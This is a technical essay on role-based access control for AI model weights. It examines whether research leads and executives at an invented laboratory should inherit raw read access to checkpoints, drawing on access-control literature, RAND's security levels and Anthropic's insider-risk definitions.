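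None of the tools in the table shows the whole route. The directory shows that Elena belongs to training-team but contains nothing about the cluster. Kubernetes gets group names from the login system and doesn't store their members. Policy Analyzer does not cover role-based access in Kubernetes, even for clusters that Google manages. To find Elena, a reviewer has to start at the volume, list the namespaces whose programs can mount it, and find every group that can start programs there. The reviewer then has to look up those groups' members in the directory, including members of nested groups.

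## Whether managers and research leads need access to weights

An administrator who has traced every route by which Carla can read a checkpoint still has to decide which to close. *The Uses of Role Hierarchies in Access Control* (Moffett and Lupu, 1999) argues that inheritance suits some kinds of hierarchy but not the one that connects managers to their staff, though it may seem odd for Carla to have fewer permissions than the Training Engineers when she is responsible for what they do. *Control Principles and Role Hierarchies* (Moffett, 1998) had already found that passing access upward can conflict with controls that many large organisations rely on, such as delegation and review.

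### Three kinds of hierarchy

A generalisation hierarchy orders roles by kind. A primary care physician is a physician, and a physician is a health care provider, so each role needs everything the more general role needs. In the laboratory, a Training Engineer is a kind of Researcher and can sensibly inherit a Researcher's permissions. Some roles, such as Staff, have no members of their own and only hold the permissions that more specialised roles share.

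An activity hierarchy groups tasks into broader activities. In Moffett and Lupu's example, a company's financial control includes financial accounting, which includes both preparing and approving accounts payable. The finance director is responsible for all of these activities, but being responsible for them doesn't mean carrying them out. If the director inherited the permissions for every task, the director could both prepare a bill for payment and approve it.

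A supervision hierarchy comes from the organisation chart. It ranks positions, each held by one person, rather than roles, which are sets of rights and duties. A company can move a role such as accounts payable from one position to another, but supervision of the people immediately below stays with the position.

A specialised role can inherit a general role's permissions because the specialised job includes the general one. That reason doesn't apply to supervision. Carla, a Research Lead, supervises Training Engineers, but a Research Lead is not a kind of Training Engineer. An administrator can test a link by reading it as a sentence. "A Training Engineer is a Researcher" is true, but "a CTO is a Security Manager" is false, so that link needs some other justification. Seven of the laboratory's 14 links fail this test, including every link through which the leads, the Infrastructure Managers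 and the CTO inherit raw read access.

### Delegation, supervision and review

Organisations have other ways to keep control of work that managers delegate. A manager who delegates an activity gives someone else full authority to carry it out and gives up the immediate power to do it, but keeps the right to take the activity back. The manager also remains accountable, and usually can't escape blame by saying somebody else did the work.

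Supervision focuses on the person doing the work and includes monitoring, appraising, advising and admonishing them. Moffett and Lupu considered these activities beyond any access control system of their day. In a review, another person, often the immediate superior, examines a specific piece of work after it is done.

Moffett and Lupu express delegation as a change in permissions. Suppose Carla has a set of activities R1 and delegates part of it, R2, to an engineer called Farid:

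- Before: Carla may perform R1.
- After: Farid may perform R2. Carla may perform R1 \ R2, and may revoke the delegation.

If R1 consists of planning an experiment, training the model and judging the results, and R2 is only the training, then Carla keeps the planning and judging but gives up the training and raw read. Under inheritance she would keep all three tasks.

These rules need some adapting for weights. A manager cannot delegate the same activity twice without revoking the first delegation, so Carla could appoint only one Training Engineer unless the laboratory treated the whole team as the delegate. Revocation is a bigger problem, because it returns the activity to the manager. Carla could revoke Farid's access, copy a checkpoint and delegate the training to him again. A lead should be able to end an engineer's access without acquiring it. Moffett and Lupu describe earlier schemes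 in which a security administrator can similarly grant authority without being able to use it.

They conclude that hierarchies are more useful for controlling changes in access than for passing permissions upward. One possible rule lets managers delegate only to people immediately below them. Carla could then decide who on her team trains models, but she could not give the job to a friend in another department.

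Review after the fact works best when an organisation can undo a mistake. A bank can often reverse a payment, but a developer cannot recall a leaked checkpoint, so review protects weights less well than it protects money. This is a good reason to limit what Training Engineers can copy, but it does little to justify giving their managers raw read access, which would add people who could leak a checkpoint.

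### When a manager might inherit access

Moffett and Lupu do find some uses for upward inheritance. A company might let managers read any document their staff can read, once someone has marked it complete. This condition stops managers from copying a draft before it is ready.

Applied to checkpoints, this rule would keep Carla out of half-trained models but let her read the finished one, which is the most valuable to a thief. The rule protects a document's integrity, and Moffett and Lupu assume that the author's superiors pose no risk to its confidentiality. With weights, every additional reader could steal the file or lose control of their account. Carla would also learn very little from opening the weights file, since it contains only numbers. A report on the model's training and test results would be more useful to her, and the rule for completed documents suits that report well.

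Managers may also need to cover for someone who is suddenly absent. Moffett and Lupu mention the traditional solution, a password in an envelope in the absent person's desk, which makes it impossible to tell who did what. They suggest letting permissions pass up only one level, so the immediate superior can act in an emergency, and having an independent person or a more senior manager review what the superior did.

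The laboratory has 12 Training Engineers, so a colleague can usually cover for one who is ill. Limiting inheritance to one level would remove raw read access only from the CTO, leaving 27 people with it instead of 28. The Research Leads and Infrastructure Managers would keep that access all year, though they would need it on only a few days. Emergency access should be an exception with its own procedure.

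The last case is an expert-led organisation where the boss is very proactive and formal controls do not apply. Many research groups probably have a boss like this. But a developer that has promised regulators or the public to protect its weights from insiders has accepted formal controls, even if its culture is relaxed. The argument also depends on the boss's expertise, so it might cover a lead who trains models but not a CTO who has never trained one.

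Moffett and Lupu themselves call these uses "rather unimportant". They doubt that the first two justify adding an inheritance mechanism, given the exceptions each would need.

### A bank without inheritance

Dresdner Bank ran a very large role system without inheritance. *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* (Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, 2001) describes the system, FUB, which the bank had used since 1990. The bank had 50,659 employees and 1,459 branches. About 40,000 people used FUB, which controlled access to more than 60 applications.

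A role in FUB combines an official position, such as Clerk or Group Manager, with a job function, such as financial analyst. The bank had 65 positions and 368 functions, which would allow 23,920 roles. It used only about 1,300, or roughly three for every hundred users, because many combinations, such as secretary and board member, did not occur in practice. The personnel database sent FUB an updated list of positions and functions every night, so a promotion quickly changed a person's role.

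Rank affected access only where an administrator had given rights to a particular combination of rank and function. In an example from Schaad and colleagues, a financial analyst with the rank of Clerk has 16 access rights in three applications. A Group Manager with the same function has those 16 and six more. Without inheritance, administrators have to list all 22 rights for the Group Manager instead of only the extra six.

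Schaad and colleagues see this economy as the argument for adding inheritance, but they raise several objections. An inheritance link that suits the Group Manager might give the Head of Division more rights than that job requires. If clerks later needed a right that their managers should not have, the bank would have to dismantle part of the hierarchy. Inheritance could also break separation of duties, so the bank would have to re-examine its whole table of rights before introducing it.

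Schaad and colleagues give an example of broken separation of duties at a software company, where a project manager who inherits a senior programmer's right to read the code repository might ship bad code before the programmer has released it. Li and colleagues, by contrast, used a Project Manager who inherits from Programmer to illustrate the benefits of hierarchies. Schaad and colleagues' objection applies fairly directly to checkpoints, because a lead under deadline pressure could hand over a model that the Evaluators have not finished testing.

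The case study does not explain why the bank left out inheritance or conclude whether the bank should add it. It shows that a company with tens of thousands of users can manage without inheritance, but not that the result was safer. FUB had other weaknesses. The bank could give an employee up to four roles, for example to cover for a sick colleague, and because FUB had no sessions, all of them were active at once. A stand-in also could not receive only some of the absent person's rights.

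The bank also split the administration of access among three groups. The personnel department assigned people to roles, each application's administrators defined its access rights, and FUB's administrators connected roles to applications. The rights appeared in FUB only as numbers, such as 203 for creating a customer account, and FUB's administrators did not know what the numbers meant. Schaad and colleagues count this as a benefit, but it could be a drawback for weights, because an administrator who sees only a number can't tell that the right lets regional managers read checkpoints. Someone who understands the right has to check which roles have it.

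### RAND's interviews and limits

RAND's 2024 study addressed how many people should have access to model weights. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, although its conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were government information security specialists, six were prominent security experts from industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats.

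The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts that number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND does not report how many experts took each side or where they worked. It would be useful to know whether the opponents were security staff or people who stood to lose their own access.

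RAND argues that restricted interfaces ease the conflict between security and productivity, because people can work with weights without being able to copy them easily. It also observes that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to the whole file. Its detailed recommendations for SL3, the level meant to stop insiders, set different limits for different kinds of access:

| Access at SL3 | RAND's limit | Example of use |
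|---|---|---|
| Sending text and receiving the model's output | Open to ordinary users | Trying out a model |
| Approved interfaces for fine-tuning | Trusted researchers, with no number given | Training a variant of the model |
| Running any code, with limited output | 100 people | Studying the model's internals |
| Direct access on an isolated network | 50 people | Debugging with existing tools |
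| Making copies of the weights | 20 people | Setting up a new data centre |

The fine-tuning interfaces let a researcher train a model without reading its weights. One accepts numerical inputs and returns the outputs of the model's final layer. The other accepts gradients, which indicate how those outputs should change, and returns the gradients of the inputs. On the isolated network, engineers can view whatever they like, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

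The experts may disagree partly because "access to the weights" is vague. Someone who wants to cut the number of people with access to the low tens might have in mind the last row of the table, where RAND's own limit is 20, while someone who finds this infeasible might be thinking of all the researchers who run programs on a model.

A cap on numbers does little to test whether each person needs access. The invented laboratory has 28 people with raw read, well below the limit of 50 for the isolated network, but 12 of them have it only through inheritance. RAND's other condition is more useful here because it restricts the more flexible interfaces to people with a concrete need, and managing someone does not count as a concrete need. The looser rule at SL2 allows access for the full relevant development team, which could easily include a lead. But SL2 does not aim to stop insiders, even though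 RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level.

Nobody has permanent access to the weights at SL3, so people must renew their permissions periodically. Several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, must also approve each full copy of the weights. The executive can approve a copy without opening the file.

RAND's higher security levels address senior people's influence as well as their technical access. SL4 includes vetting investors and others in positions of influence, and SL5 includes personal protection for executives. A developer can take these precautions whether or not its executives can read the raw weights.

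RAND presents its levels as benchmarks, not as a standard. Later work has made some of them more specific. For example, Thiergart and colleagues' ban on interactive coding next to the weights would apply to research leads as well as engineers. RAND itself has extended the framework from weights to the methods behind them.

### Research methods and weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how a developer can protect the methods and design knowledge that improve its models. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but these methods exist in code, documents, conversations and the minds of researchers and executives. The paper's central recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information, people and systems so that fewer individuals know everything. At the two highest security levels, Brass-Gershovich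 and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for methods than for weights.

The weights are a good place to start when restricting research leads' access. A research lead can't direct experiments without knowing how they work, so the laboratory would find it hard to keep its methods from her. But if she doesn't work with the weight files, it can withhold them with little disruption.

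Withholding the weights also matters more for someone with Carla's knowledge, because a thief who had both the weights and the methods could improve the model as well as run it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them. With raw read access, Carla could therefore learn something about the methods of teams whose work the laboratory has deliberately kept separate from hers.

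### Anthropic's definition of an insider

A company can promise to protect its weights from employees and still exclude the employees with the most access. In May 2025, Anthropic did this in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy's ASL-3 Security Standard applies to models above certain thresholds of dangerous capability. It lists internal employees among the groups that might try to steal weights, but a footnote divides insiders into two groups:

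- Basic insider risk comes from someone who has no persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights. The standard promises robust controls against it.
- Sophisticated insider risk comes from someone who has persistent access to such systems, or who can request time-limited access. The standard leaves it out of scope.

This definition of "sophisticated" depends only on access, not on skill or planning as the word usually suggests. A research lead who can read checkpoints counts as sophisticated even if they have never used the permission and would not know how to steal a file. ASL-3 also differs from RAND's SL3, which aims to stop disgruntled employees, including those with authorised access.

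The exclusion was narrower before the new version took effect on May 14, 2025. According to Anthropic's record of changes, earlier versions explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company also released Claude Opus 4, its first deployment under ASL-3, in May 2025.

Role inheritance would enlarge the group that the standard excludes. If the invented laboratory adopted this definition, all 28 people with raw read access would be sophisticated insiders, including the 12 who inherited it. An administrator who linked two roles could move a whole team outside the standard's scope without anyone deciding to do so. Removing Carla's inherited access would bring her back within scope only if she could not request temporary access instead.

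The wording led to a public dispute in November 2025. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) concerns the cloud companies that run Claude. The standard promises protection against corporate espionage teams, and Claude's weights are in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that such a team, with support from an executive at one of these companies, could probably get physical access to a machine and extract the weights. This would put Anthropic in breach of its policy unless those companies' staff counted as insiders, and Habryka thought "insiders" plainly meant people who work at Anthropic.

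Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but he could not discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic also replied that the threat was out of scope. Karnofsky thought it natural to group together everyone with authorised access, whether or not they worked for the company, because they are hard to secure against and the company has its own reasons to keep the group small and vet its members. Habryka estimated that this reading could make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, while the people Habryka had consulted expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised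 access, but agreed to push for a clearer policy.

Karnofsky later explained that by "sophisticated insiders" he had meant people authorised to access the weights, and that he did not know why the footnote referred instead to systems that process them. He believed Anthropic was well protected against partners' employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorisation. Habryka remained unconvinced.

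The footnote was badly worded, as Karnofsky more or less conceded. But neither side's reading helps with senior staff, because an Anthropic research lead with authorised access to weights would be a sophisticated insider under both. Karnofsky's defence of the category also depends on the company carefully choosing who belongs to it. Relying on that is reasonable for engineers whom a security team has vetted for a particular job, but much less so for people who inherited access from a role below theirs.

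Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, covers senior insiders more broadly, but only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which are separate from the company's own plans. The recommendation applies once AI can replace all of a company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. A developer should then make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the most access could not use the AI to help cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO", as well as on the most privileged technical staff.

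Anthropic says that it cannot commit to the industry recommendations alone. The recommendations accept compartmentalisation, controls, monitoring or a mixture, so a CEO could keep raw read access if the company could monitor its use well enough. In its own plans, Anthropic promises to collect logs of all critical AI development and to use AI to look for threats, including worrying behaviour by human insiders and by AI systems. This might catch a research director copying a checkpoint, but possibly only after the copy had left the building.

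Neither the 2025 standard nor this recommendation gives the number of people who can read weights, their job titles or how many are managers. The standard calls for "weight access minimization" but sets no maximum. Developers have good reason to keep names and technical details secret, because these would help an attacker choose a target. The total number of people with access would help an attacker much less, and publishing it would let outsiders see whether it was growing. A developer could also report how many of those people had used their access in the past year.

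### What a research lead needs

Carla's job becomes easier to match with permissions if the laboratory divides it into tasks:

| Task | What Carla needs | Does she need raw read? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a training run | Permission to read its measurements and results | No |
| Try out a model | Mediated access | No |
| Decide whether a model is ready | Test reports and the right to approve | No |
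| Choose who works on checkpoints | The right to approve members of a role, without joining it | No |
| Find out who opened a checkpoint | Permission to read the logs | No |
| Study a model's internals | Permission to run code with limited output | Usually not |
| Debug a failed run with existing tools | Direct access in an isolated environment | Yes, or something close to it |

Most of a manager's work is in the first five rows. Even the decision whether to release a model depends on reports. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received a written report on a model's safeguards and decided whether the safeguards were good enough. They could consult experts inside and outside the company, and then had to share their decision with the board. This procedure didn't require either of them to open the weights, though the policy doesn't show whether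 they could.

Reports can be wrong, and the people who write them may want their project to look good, so Carla needs a way to check what she reads. She can send the model her own test questions, ask a different Evaluator to repeat a test, or compare the report with the original measurements. She would learn more about the model's behaviour from any of these than from a copy of the weight file.

Mediated access also has risks, since staff tools may have fewer safeguards than the public product, as Anthropic mentions in its recommendations on insiders. A lead with an unrestricted internal version could misuse the model without copying anything, so the laboratory still has to regulate and monitor its use. But the laboratory can withdraw mediated access from someone it no longer trusts.

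Approval rights need more care than the table suggests. At SL3, RAND wants at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code. If Carla proposes a change and Farid is the second approver, he can stop it only by refusing his own manager. The second approval should come from someone who does not report to her.

### Leads who work on the models themselves

Some research leads still train models, and the case for giving them raw read is much stronger. A lead may be the most experienced engineer on the team and the only one who has seen a particular failure before. When a large training run starts to go wrong, that person may have to load several checkpoints, compare their values and try a repair. The tools they know may require the full weights, so until the laboratory has built restricted versions of those tools, a rule against raw read could prevent the lead from helping.

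Such delays are expensive. If a training run costs $78 million, the figure reported for GPT-4, and lasts 100 days, each lost day costs $780,000. A wrong diagnosis could waste far more. A lead who never looks inside a model may also overlook problems that nobody thought to report. The experts who told RAND that large cuts in access were infeasible or unjustified may have had work like this in mind.

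This is a convincing argument for access, but it depends on the lead's work rather than rank, and would apply equally to an engineer with no staff. The laboratory can make a hands-on lead a direct member of Training Engineer, so that the lead's name is on the list and a reviewer can ask what the access is for. Inheritance gives all eight leads the same permission, whether or not they debug training runs. If two of the eight need raw read, and the Infrastructure Managers and the CTO do not, replacing inheritance with direct membership reduces the number of people who have it from 28 to 18.

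A hands-on lead should work under the same restrictions as the other engineers. Under RAND's recommendations for SL3, this would mean using the isolated network for tools that need the full weights and renewing permission regularly. A lead who expects to repair training runs at night needs to arrange access in advance, because a security review could delay the repair too long.

Laboratories have a reason to be stricter with leads than with engineers. A lead often knows more of the laboratory's methods, can approve other people's requests and may be harder for colleagues to challenge. Anyone who takes over the lead's account gets all of this along with the weights. A laboratory might reasonably ask a lead who wants raw read access to give up the right to approve access while they have it.

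A long gap in a lead's activation logs would give someone outside the research team good reason to ask what the lead would do with the weights that none of the 12 Training Engineers could. The gap would not prove that the lead doesn't need raw read access, because serious failures may be rare.

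## Ways to stop permissions from passing upward

Once the laboratory decides that its managers do not need raw read, it has to remove that permission without disrupting the rest of their access. Depending on the method, between 16 and 28 people will still have raw read. Some methods also protect the weights less than they appear to on a diagram of the hierarchy.

### Cutting links

An administrator can delete the links through which managers inherit the permission. Crampton and Loizou's *Administrative Scope* describes a reduced hierarchy with no links between the project leaders and the engineers. A leader who needs an engineer's permissions has to be assigned directly to the engineers' role. A separate relation records who administers each role, so a manager can choose a role's members without being a member.

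In the laboratory, the administrator would cut the links from Research Lead to Training Engineer and from Infrastructure Manager to Storage Operator. That leaves only the 12 Training Engineers and four Storage Operators with raw read, 16 people in total. The Research Leads keep their email and their general research permissions through Evaluator. The Infrastructure Managers have no other link, so the administrator must also place their role directly above Infrastructure Engineer.

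The drawback is that a link carries all of a role's permissions. If Training Engineer also includes permission to view the measurements from a training run, the leads lose that permission too. The administrator can assign it to Research Lead directly, but has to remember to do the same for every later permission the leads should share.

Deleting the two links can also leave the CTO with raw read if the product preserves implied links, as Crampton and Loizou's model does. The leads and Infrastructure Managers would lose raw read, but the CTO, one level above them, would keep it. Seventeen people would then have raw read, and the CTO would still have key release. The administrator would have to delete two more links, from the CTO role to Training Engineer and to Storage Operator, which become direct only after the first two deletions.

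### Private roles

A private role withholds some permissions from managers but lets them inherit most of the others. Sandhu and colleagues describe a project supervisor whose role is above both Test Engineer and Programmer. The test engineers have unfinished work that the supervisor should not see. The administrator creates a second role, Test Engineer′, above Test Engineer, enrols the engineers in it and gives it the permissions for the unfinished work. The engineers and the supervisor both inherit everything else from Test Engineer. Since no role is above Test Engineer′, nobody inherits its permissions.

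The laboratory can do the same in three steps:

1. Create a Private Training Engineer role directly above Training Engineer, and a Private Storage Operator role directly above Storage Operator.
2. Move the 12 engineers and the four operators into the new roles.
3. Attach raw read to the two private roles and revoke it from the two original ones.

The number of people with raw read falls from 28 to 16. The engineers and operators can do everything they could before, and the leads can still view training measurements. Carla can't get around the change by activating the Private Training Engineer role, because she isn't authorized for that role.

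Moving raw read alone is not enough, because the CTO still inherits storage administration and key release, which together give effectively the same access. The laboratory should also move key release to a Private Key Custodian role, which would reduce the number of people who can release keys from six to three.

Private roles need some upkeep. An administrator might attach a new permission on the weights to the shared Training Engineer role out of habit, and all the managers above that role would inherit it. Someone might also enrol a new engineer in the shared role by mistake. Sandhu and colleagues suggest preventing the second mistake by limiting the shared role to zero members, so that engineers have to be enrolled in the private one.

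Sandhu and colleagues' suggested limit works only if a product counts just the direct members of a role. Jansen (1998), in *A Revised Model for Role-Based Access Control*, counts everyone authorized for a role, including people who inherit membership, and requires a senior role's limit to be no higher than that of any role it inherits from. Under Jansen's rules, a limit of zero on Training Engineer would also empty the private role, along with Research Lead and CTO.

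A private role also stops being private once someone places another role above it, and ANSI's AddInheritance command does not check for this. Sandhu and colleagues mention rules that limit how many senior roles a role may have. A limit of zero would keep Private Training Engineer private, but the standard has no command for setting such a limit, so a vendor would have to add one. Otherwise, a reviewer can regularly check whether any roles have been placed above the private ones.

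### Private subhierarchies

Sometimes a team's leader should have the team's private permissions, but people higher up should not. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of a subproject with four roles: one for permissions that all its members share, two for separate tasks, and one for its supervisor. The supervisor of the whole project is above all four. To keep some permissions within the subproject, the administrator duplicates the four roles and links the copies in the same pattern. The originals keep the permissions that the project supervisor may inherit, and the copies hold the private ones. The subproject's members all belong to the copies.

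If all eight Research Leads did debug training runs, the laboratory could add a Private Research Lead role above both Research Lead and Private Training Engineer. The leads would inherit raw read, but the CTO would not. With Private Storage Operator also in place, 24 people would have raw read. If only two leads needed it, adding them directly to Private Training Engineer would be simpler.

Moffett and Lupu object that private roles add complexity. If employees keep private files on the company's computers, or want to protect drafts from their superiors, every user needs a private role, and the extra roles add as much work as inheritance saves.

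The laboratory needs only three private roles to protect raw read and key release. Having to add 148 to its existing 12 roles would be a serious problem. The number of roles becomes a stronger objection if the laboratory controls access to each model separately. With ten models, it would need 20 private roles for raw read alone, and administrators would have to retire them as models went out of use. Even so, 20 roles are a reasonable burden for protecting the weights, since a reviewer can simply list their members.

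### Blocking selected permissions

Some systems let an administrator block particular permissions from being inherited. The laboratory would mark raw read as blocked on Training Engineer and Storage Operator and leave its roles and links as they are. This is less work than creating private roles, but Sandhu and colleagues prefer private roles because blocking means the hierarchy no longer accurately shows who has which permissions.

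With the blocks in place, the CTO role would still be above Training Engineer in the diagram, and a reviewer's usual search upward from a checkpoint would still return 28 names. The reviewer would have to know about the blocks and check each one to find the false alarms. The same search returns the right 16 people when the organization uses private roles, without a list of exceptions.

Blocking may not remove the access, because Carla might still be able to activate Training Engineer and read a checkpoint. The block reduces the number of people who can obtain raw read from 28 to 16 only if the product also prevents managers from activating the junior role; otherwise, all 28 still can.

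### Permissions with a direction

Blocking treats upward inheritance as normal and makes exceptions to it. Crampton (2003), in *On Permissions, Inheritance and Role Hierarchies*, instead makes the direction part of each permission. A permission in this model is a pair (o, M), where o is an object and M is a set of access modes, such as read and write. Each permission is also "up", "down" or "neutral". Its effective roles are the roles that can use it:

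- For an up permission, the roles to which an administrator has attached it and all the roles above them.
- For a down permission, those roles and all the roles below them.
- For a neutral permission, only the roles to which an administrator has attached it.

A session may use the permission p if at least one active role is an effective role:

active(s) ∩ effective_roles(p) ≠ ∅

An ordinary role hierarchy is the special case in which every permission is an up permission, inherited by more senior roles. Down permissions, which junior roles inherit, are useful for a file such as an audit log, which junior roles must write to and senior roles may read but must not change.

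Raw read on a checkpoint is the permission (checkpoint, {read}), attached to Training Engineer and Storage Operator. Its direction has a large effect:

| Direction | Effective roles | People assigned to those roles | People who can activate one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Training Engineer, Storage Operator, Research Lead, Infrastructure Manager, CTO | 28 | 28 |
| Neutral | Training Engineer, Storage Operator | 16 | 28 |
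| Down | Training Engineer, Storage Operator, Researcher, Infrastructure Engineer, Staff | 106 | 148 |

Neutral is the right choice for weights, and it also protects against a mistake that simple blocking could miss. Training Engineers save checkpoints as well as load them, so the laboratory might define a combined permission (checkpoint, {read, write}). Crampton requires a stronger permission on the same object to be neutral or have the same direction as the weaker one. If raw read is neutral, the combined permission must be neutral too, so an administrator cannot accidentally pass raw read upward as part of it. The rule does not cover a backup copy of the checkpoint, which is a separate object with its own permissions.

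The last column of the table shows the weakness, which Crampton acknowledges: as with blocking, managers can still activate the junior roles. Crampton suggests giving each user a "floor", a set of roles F(u) that marks how far down the hierarchy they can go:

roles that u may activate = { r : r′ ⪰ r for some (u, r′) ∈ UA, and no f in F(u) has f ⪰ r }

With a floor of Training Engineer, Carla could not activate that role or the two below it, Researcher and Staff. She could still activate Research Lead or Evaluator, and her email would work in either role because email is an up permission that reaches both. The CTO would need a floor of both Training Engineer and Storage Operator.

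Floors for the eight leads, the three Infrastructure Managers and the CTO would reduce the number of people who can obtain raw read to 16. But floors are set for each person individually, so an administrator has to add one whenever the laboratory appoints a manager. If the administrator forgets, the new manager can read the weights from the first day. With private roles, a new manager has no such access by default. Crampton left floors for further research, and commercial products may not include them.

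### Inheritance limited to one level

Moffett and Lupu suggested one-level inheritance for covering absences. As a permanent rule, it would give each role its own permissions and those of the roles directly below it:

permissions(r) = { p : (p, r′) ∈ PA for some r′ with r = r′ or r ≻≻ r′ }

The CTO would lose key release as well as raw read, but nobody else would lose raw read.

Applying this limit to every permission would also remove access that people need. Email belongs to the Staff role, and only Researcher, Infrastructure Engineer and Security Analyst are directly above it. The 100 people in those roles would keep their email and the other 48 would lose it. The laboratory would therefore have to apply the limit only to selected permissions, and then, as with blocking, a reviewer couldn't tell from the hierarchy's links who has which permissions.

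The limit also makes access depend on the number of layers. If the laboratory added a Senior Training Engineer role between Training Engineer and Research Lead, the leads would lose raw read without anyone deciding that they should, and they would regain it if the layer were later removed. And if the CTO could still activate the Research Lead role, doing so would give the CTO raw read for that session. This method is poorly suited to weights, except as a temporary arrangement for absences.

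### Limits on assigning permissions

Instead of changing how a permission passes upward, an administrator can write rules that reject certain assignments. Sandhu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of roles to which a permission may be attached, as a way to control powerful permissions. The laboratory could allow two roles for raw read and one for key release:

|{ r : (raw read, r) ∈ PA }| ≤ 2

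|{ r : (key release, r) ∈ PA }| ≤ 1

The second rule would have stopped an administrator from giving key release to the Infrastructure Engineers as a hasty fix after a server failed at night. But the first rule leaves 28 people with the raw read permission, because the three manager roles inherit it and do not appear in PA.

A stricter version would count inherited permissions as well. Five roles would then have raw read, and the laboratory would break its own rule until it removed the permission from the three manager roles. Sandhu and colleagues raise the same question about limits on how many roles a user may have, and leave open whether inherited membership should count. The stricter version is better for weights. It would also have refused the temporary link that put Evaluator above Storage Operator, which the simple version would have allowed.

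A related rule allows only one of several roles to have a given permission. In an example from Sandhu and colleagues, a company's accounts manager and purchasing manager roles cannot both have permission to issue checks. If the accounts manager has it, nobody can also give it to the purchasing manager, whether by accident or to commit fraud. They remark that most writing on exclusive roles considers only which people may hold which roles. The laboratory could let either Key Custodian or Infrastructure Engineer have key release, but not both. It could not apply the rule to Training Engineer and Storage Operator for raw read, since both need it.

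Sandhu and colleagues warn that such rules fail if two different permissions allow the same operation. This is a particular problem for weights, because a limit on raw read does not cover permission to manage an unencrypted backup or to run a program that prints the weights. The laboratory would have to identify and limit every such permission.

### Exclusive roles in a hierarchy

Static separation of duty prevents a person from being in certain roles at all, whether or not the roles are active. ANSI defines each rule as a set of roles and a number n of at least two. Nobody may be in n or more roles from the set. For instance, a company might forbid anyone to have three of its four purchasing roles. In a hierarchy, the rule counts authorized users, so inherited membership matters:

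for every t ⊆ role set with |t| ≥ n: ⋂ { authorized_users(r) : r in t } = ∅

Suppose the laboratory wants to make Storage Operator and Key Custodian exclusive, with n = 2. The CTO is an authorized user of both, so the system refuses to create the rule. The administrator must first remove the CTO from the CTO role or delete one of the role's inheritance links. Nobody can hold the CTO role while both links and the rule exist.

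The result depends on which link the administrator cuts. If it is the link from CTO to Infrastructure Manager, the CTO is no longer authorized for Storage Operator and the system accepts the separation rule. But the CTO still inherits raw read through Research Lead, and so can still read and unlock a checkpoint. Cutting the link from CTO to Security Manager instead solves the problem by removing key release from the CTO. In both cases 28 people still have raw read, because the rule separates two functions and does not reduce access to either.

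Kuhn described this weakness in 1997. If roles P and Q are exclusive, but two other roles each carry one of Q's two permissions, someone in P can join those two roles and gain everything Q offers. Kuhn therefore defines safety in terms of permissions: no person may have all the permissions that a sensitive task requires. For stealing a usable checkpoint, the condition is

{raw read, key release} ⊄ permissions(u), for every user u

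Kuhn proves that exclusive roles guarantee this kind of safety if no one can be authorized for both roles and no other role includes any of their permissions. The laboratory does not meet the second condition because Training Engineer and Storage Operator both include raw read. It needs another rule to make Training Engineer and Key Custodian exclusive. Jansen proposes a more direct rule that names the two permissions and derives the conflicting roles from them.

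The 2004 standard's formula for checking new assignments can also miss conflicts that arise through inheritance. Suppose the CTO's job is vacant when the administrator creates the rule for Storage Operator and Key Custodian. Nobody is in both roles, so the system accepts the rule. When a new CTO arrives, the AssignUser command should refuse the assignment, because the standard's text requires the rule to hold afterwards. But the printed formula adds the new person only to the users of the role named in the command, CTO. Since CTO is not in the exclusive set, the formula finds no conflict.

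AddInheritance has a similar gap. If the administrator places Security Manager above Infrastructure Manager, the formula checks for a conflict at Infrastructure Manager but not at Storage Operator below it. Each of the two Security Managers could then copy checkpoints and also release the checkpoints' keys. A product that follows the rule's definition would refuse both changes. Before relying on such a product, the laboratory should try to enrol a test account in a harmless role above two mutually exclusive roles.

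ANSI also forbids putting two roles in the same exclusive set if one inherits from the other. For example, Research Lead and Training Engineer cannot be exclusive if Research Lead inherits from Training Engineer, because every lead is automatically authorized for both. Kuhn proves the same result for pairs of roles. Exclusive roles may share a junior role, though, so Storage Operator and Key Custodian can be exclusive and still both inherit email access from Staff.

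Jansen's analysis goes further than ANSI's definition in some ways:

- Two exclusive roles may not have a common senior, even one with no members. The system would reject the laboratory's rule immediately, before a new CTO arrived.
- Exclusions pass upward. If Storage Operator and Key Custodian are exclusive, so are Infrastructure Manager and Key Custodian, Storage Operator and Security Manager, and the two manager roles.
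- If a person's role is exclusive with a second role, that person may not join a third role that has all of the second role's permissions.

The last rule addresses part of Kuhn's problem but would not help here. Training Engineer lacks storage administration, so it does not have all of Storage Operator's permissions, and a Key Custodian could still join it.

Jansen distinguishes these conflicts of interest from simple administrative rules, which may apply within a single chain. A hospital might decide that a doctor cannot be enrolled as both an intern and a physician, although Physician inherits from Intern. The laboratory could similarly bar anyone from being a direct member of both Research Lead and Training Engineer. Dan could not then have been promoted to Research Lead until somebody removed him from his old role.

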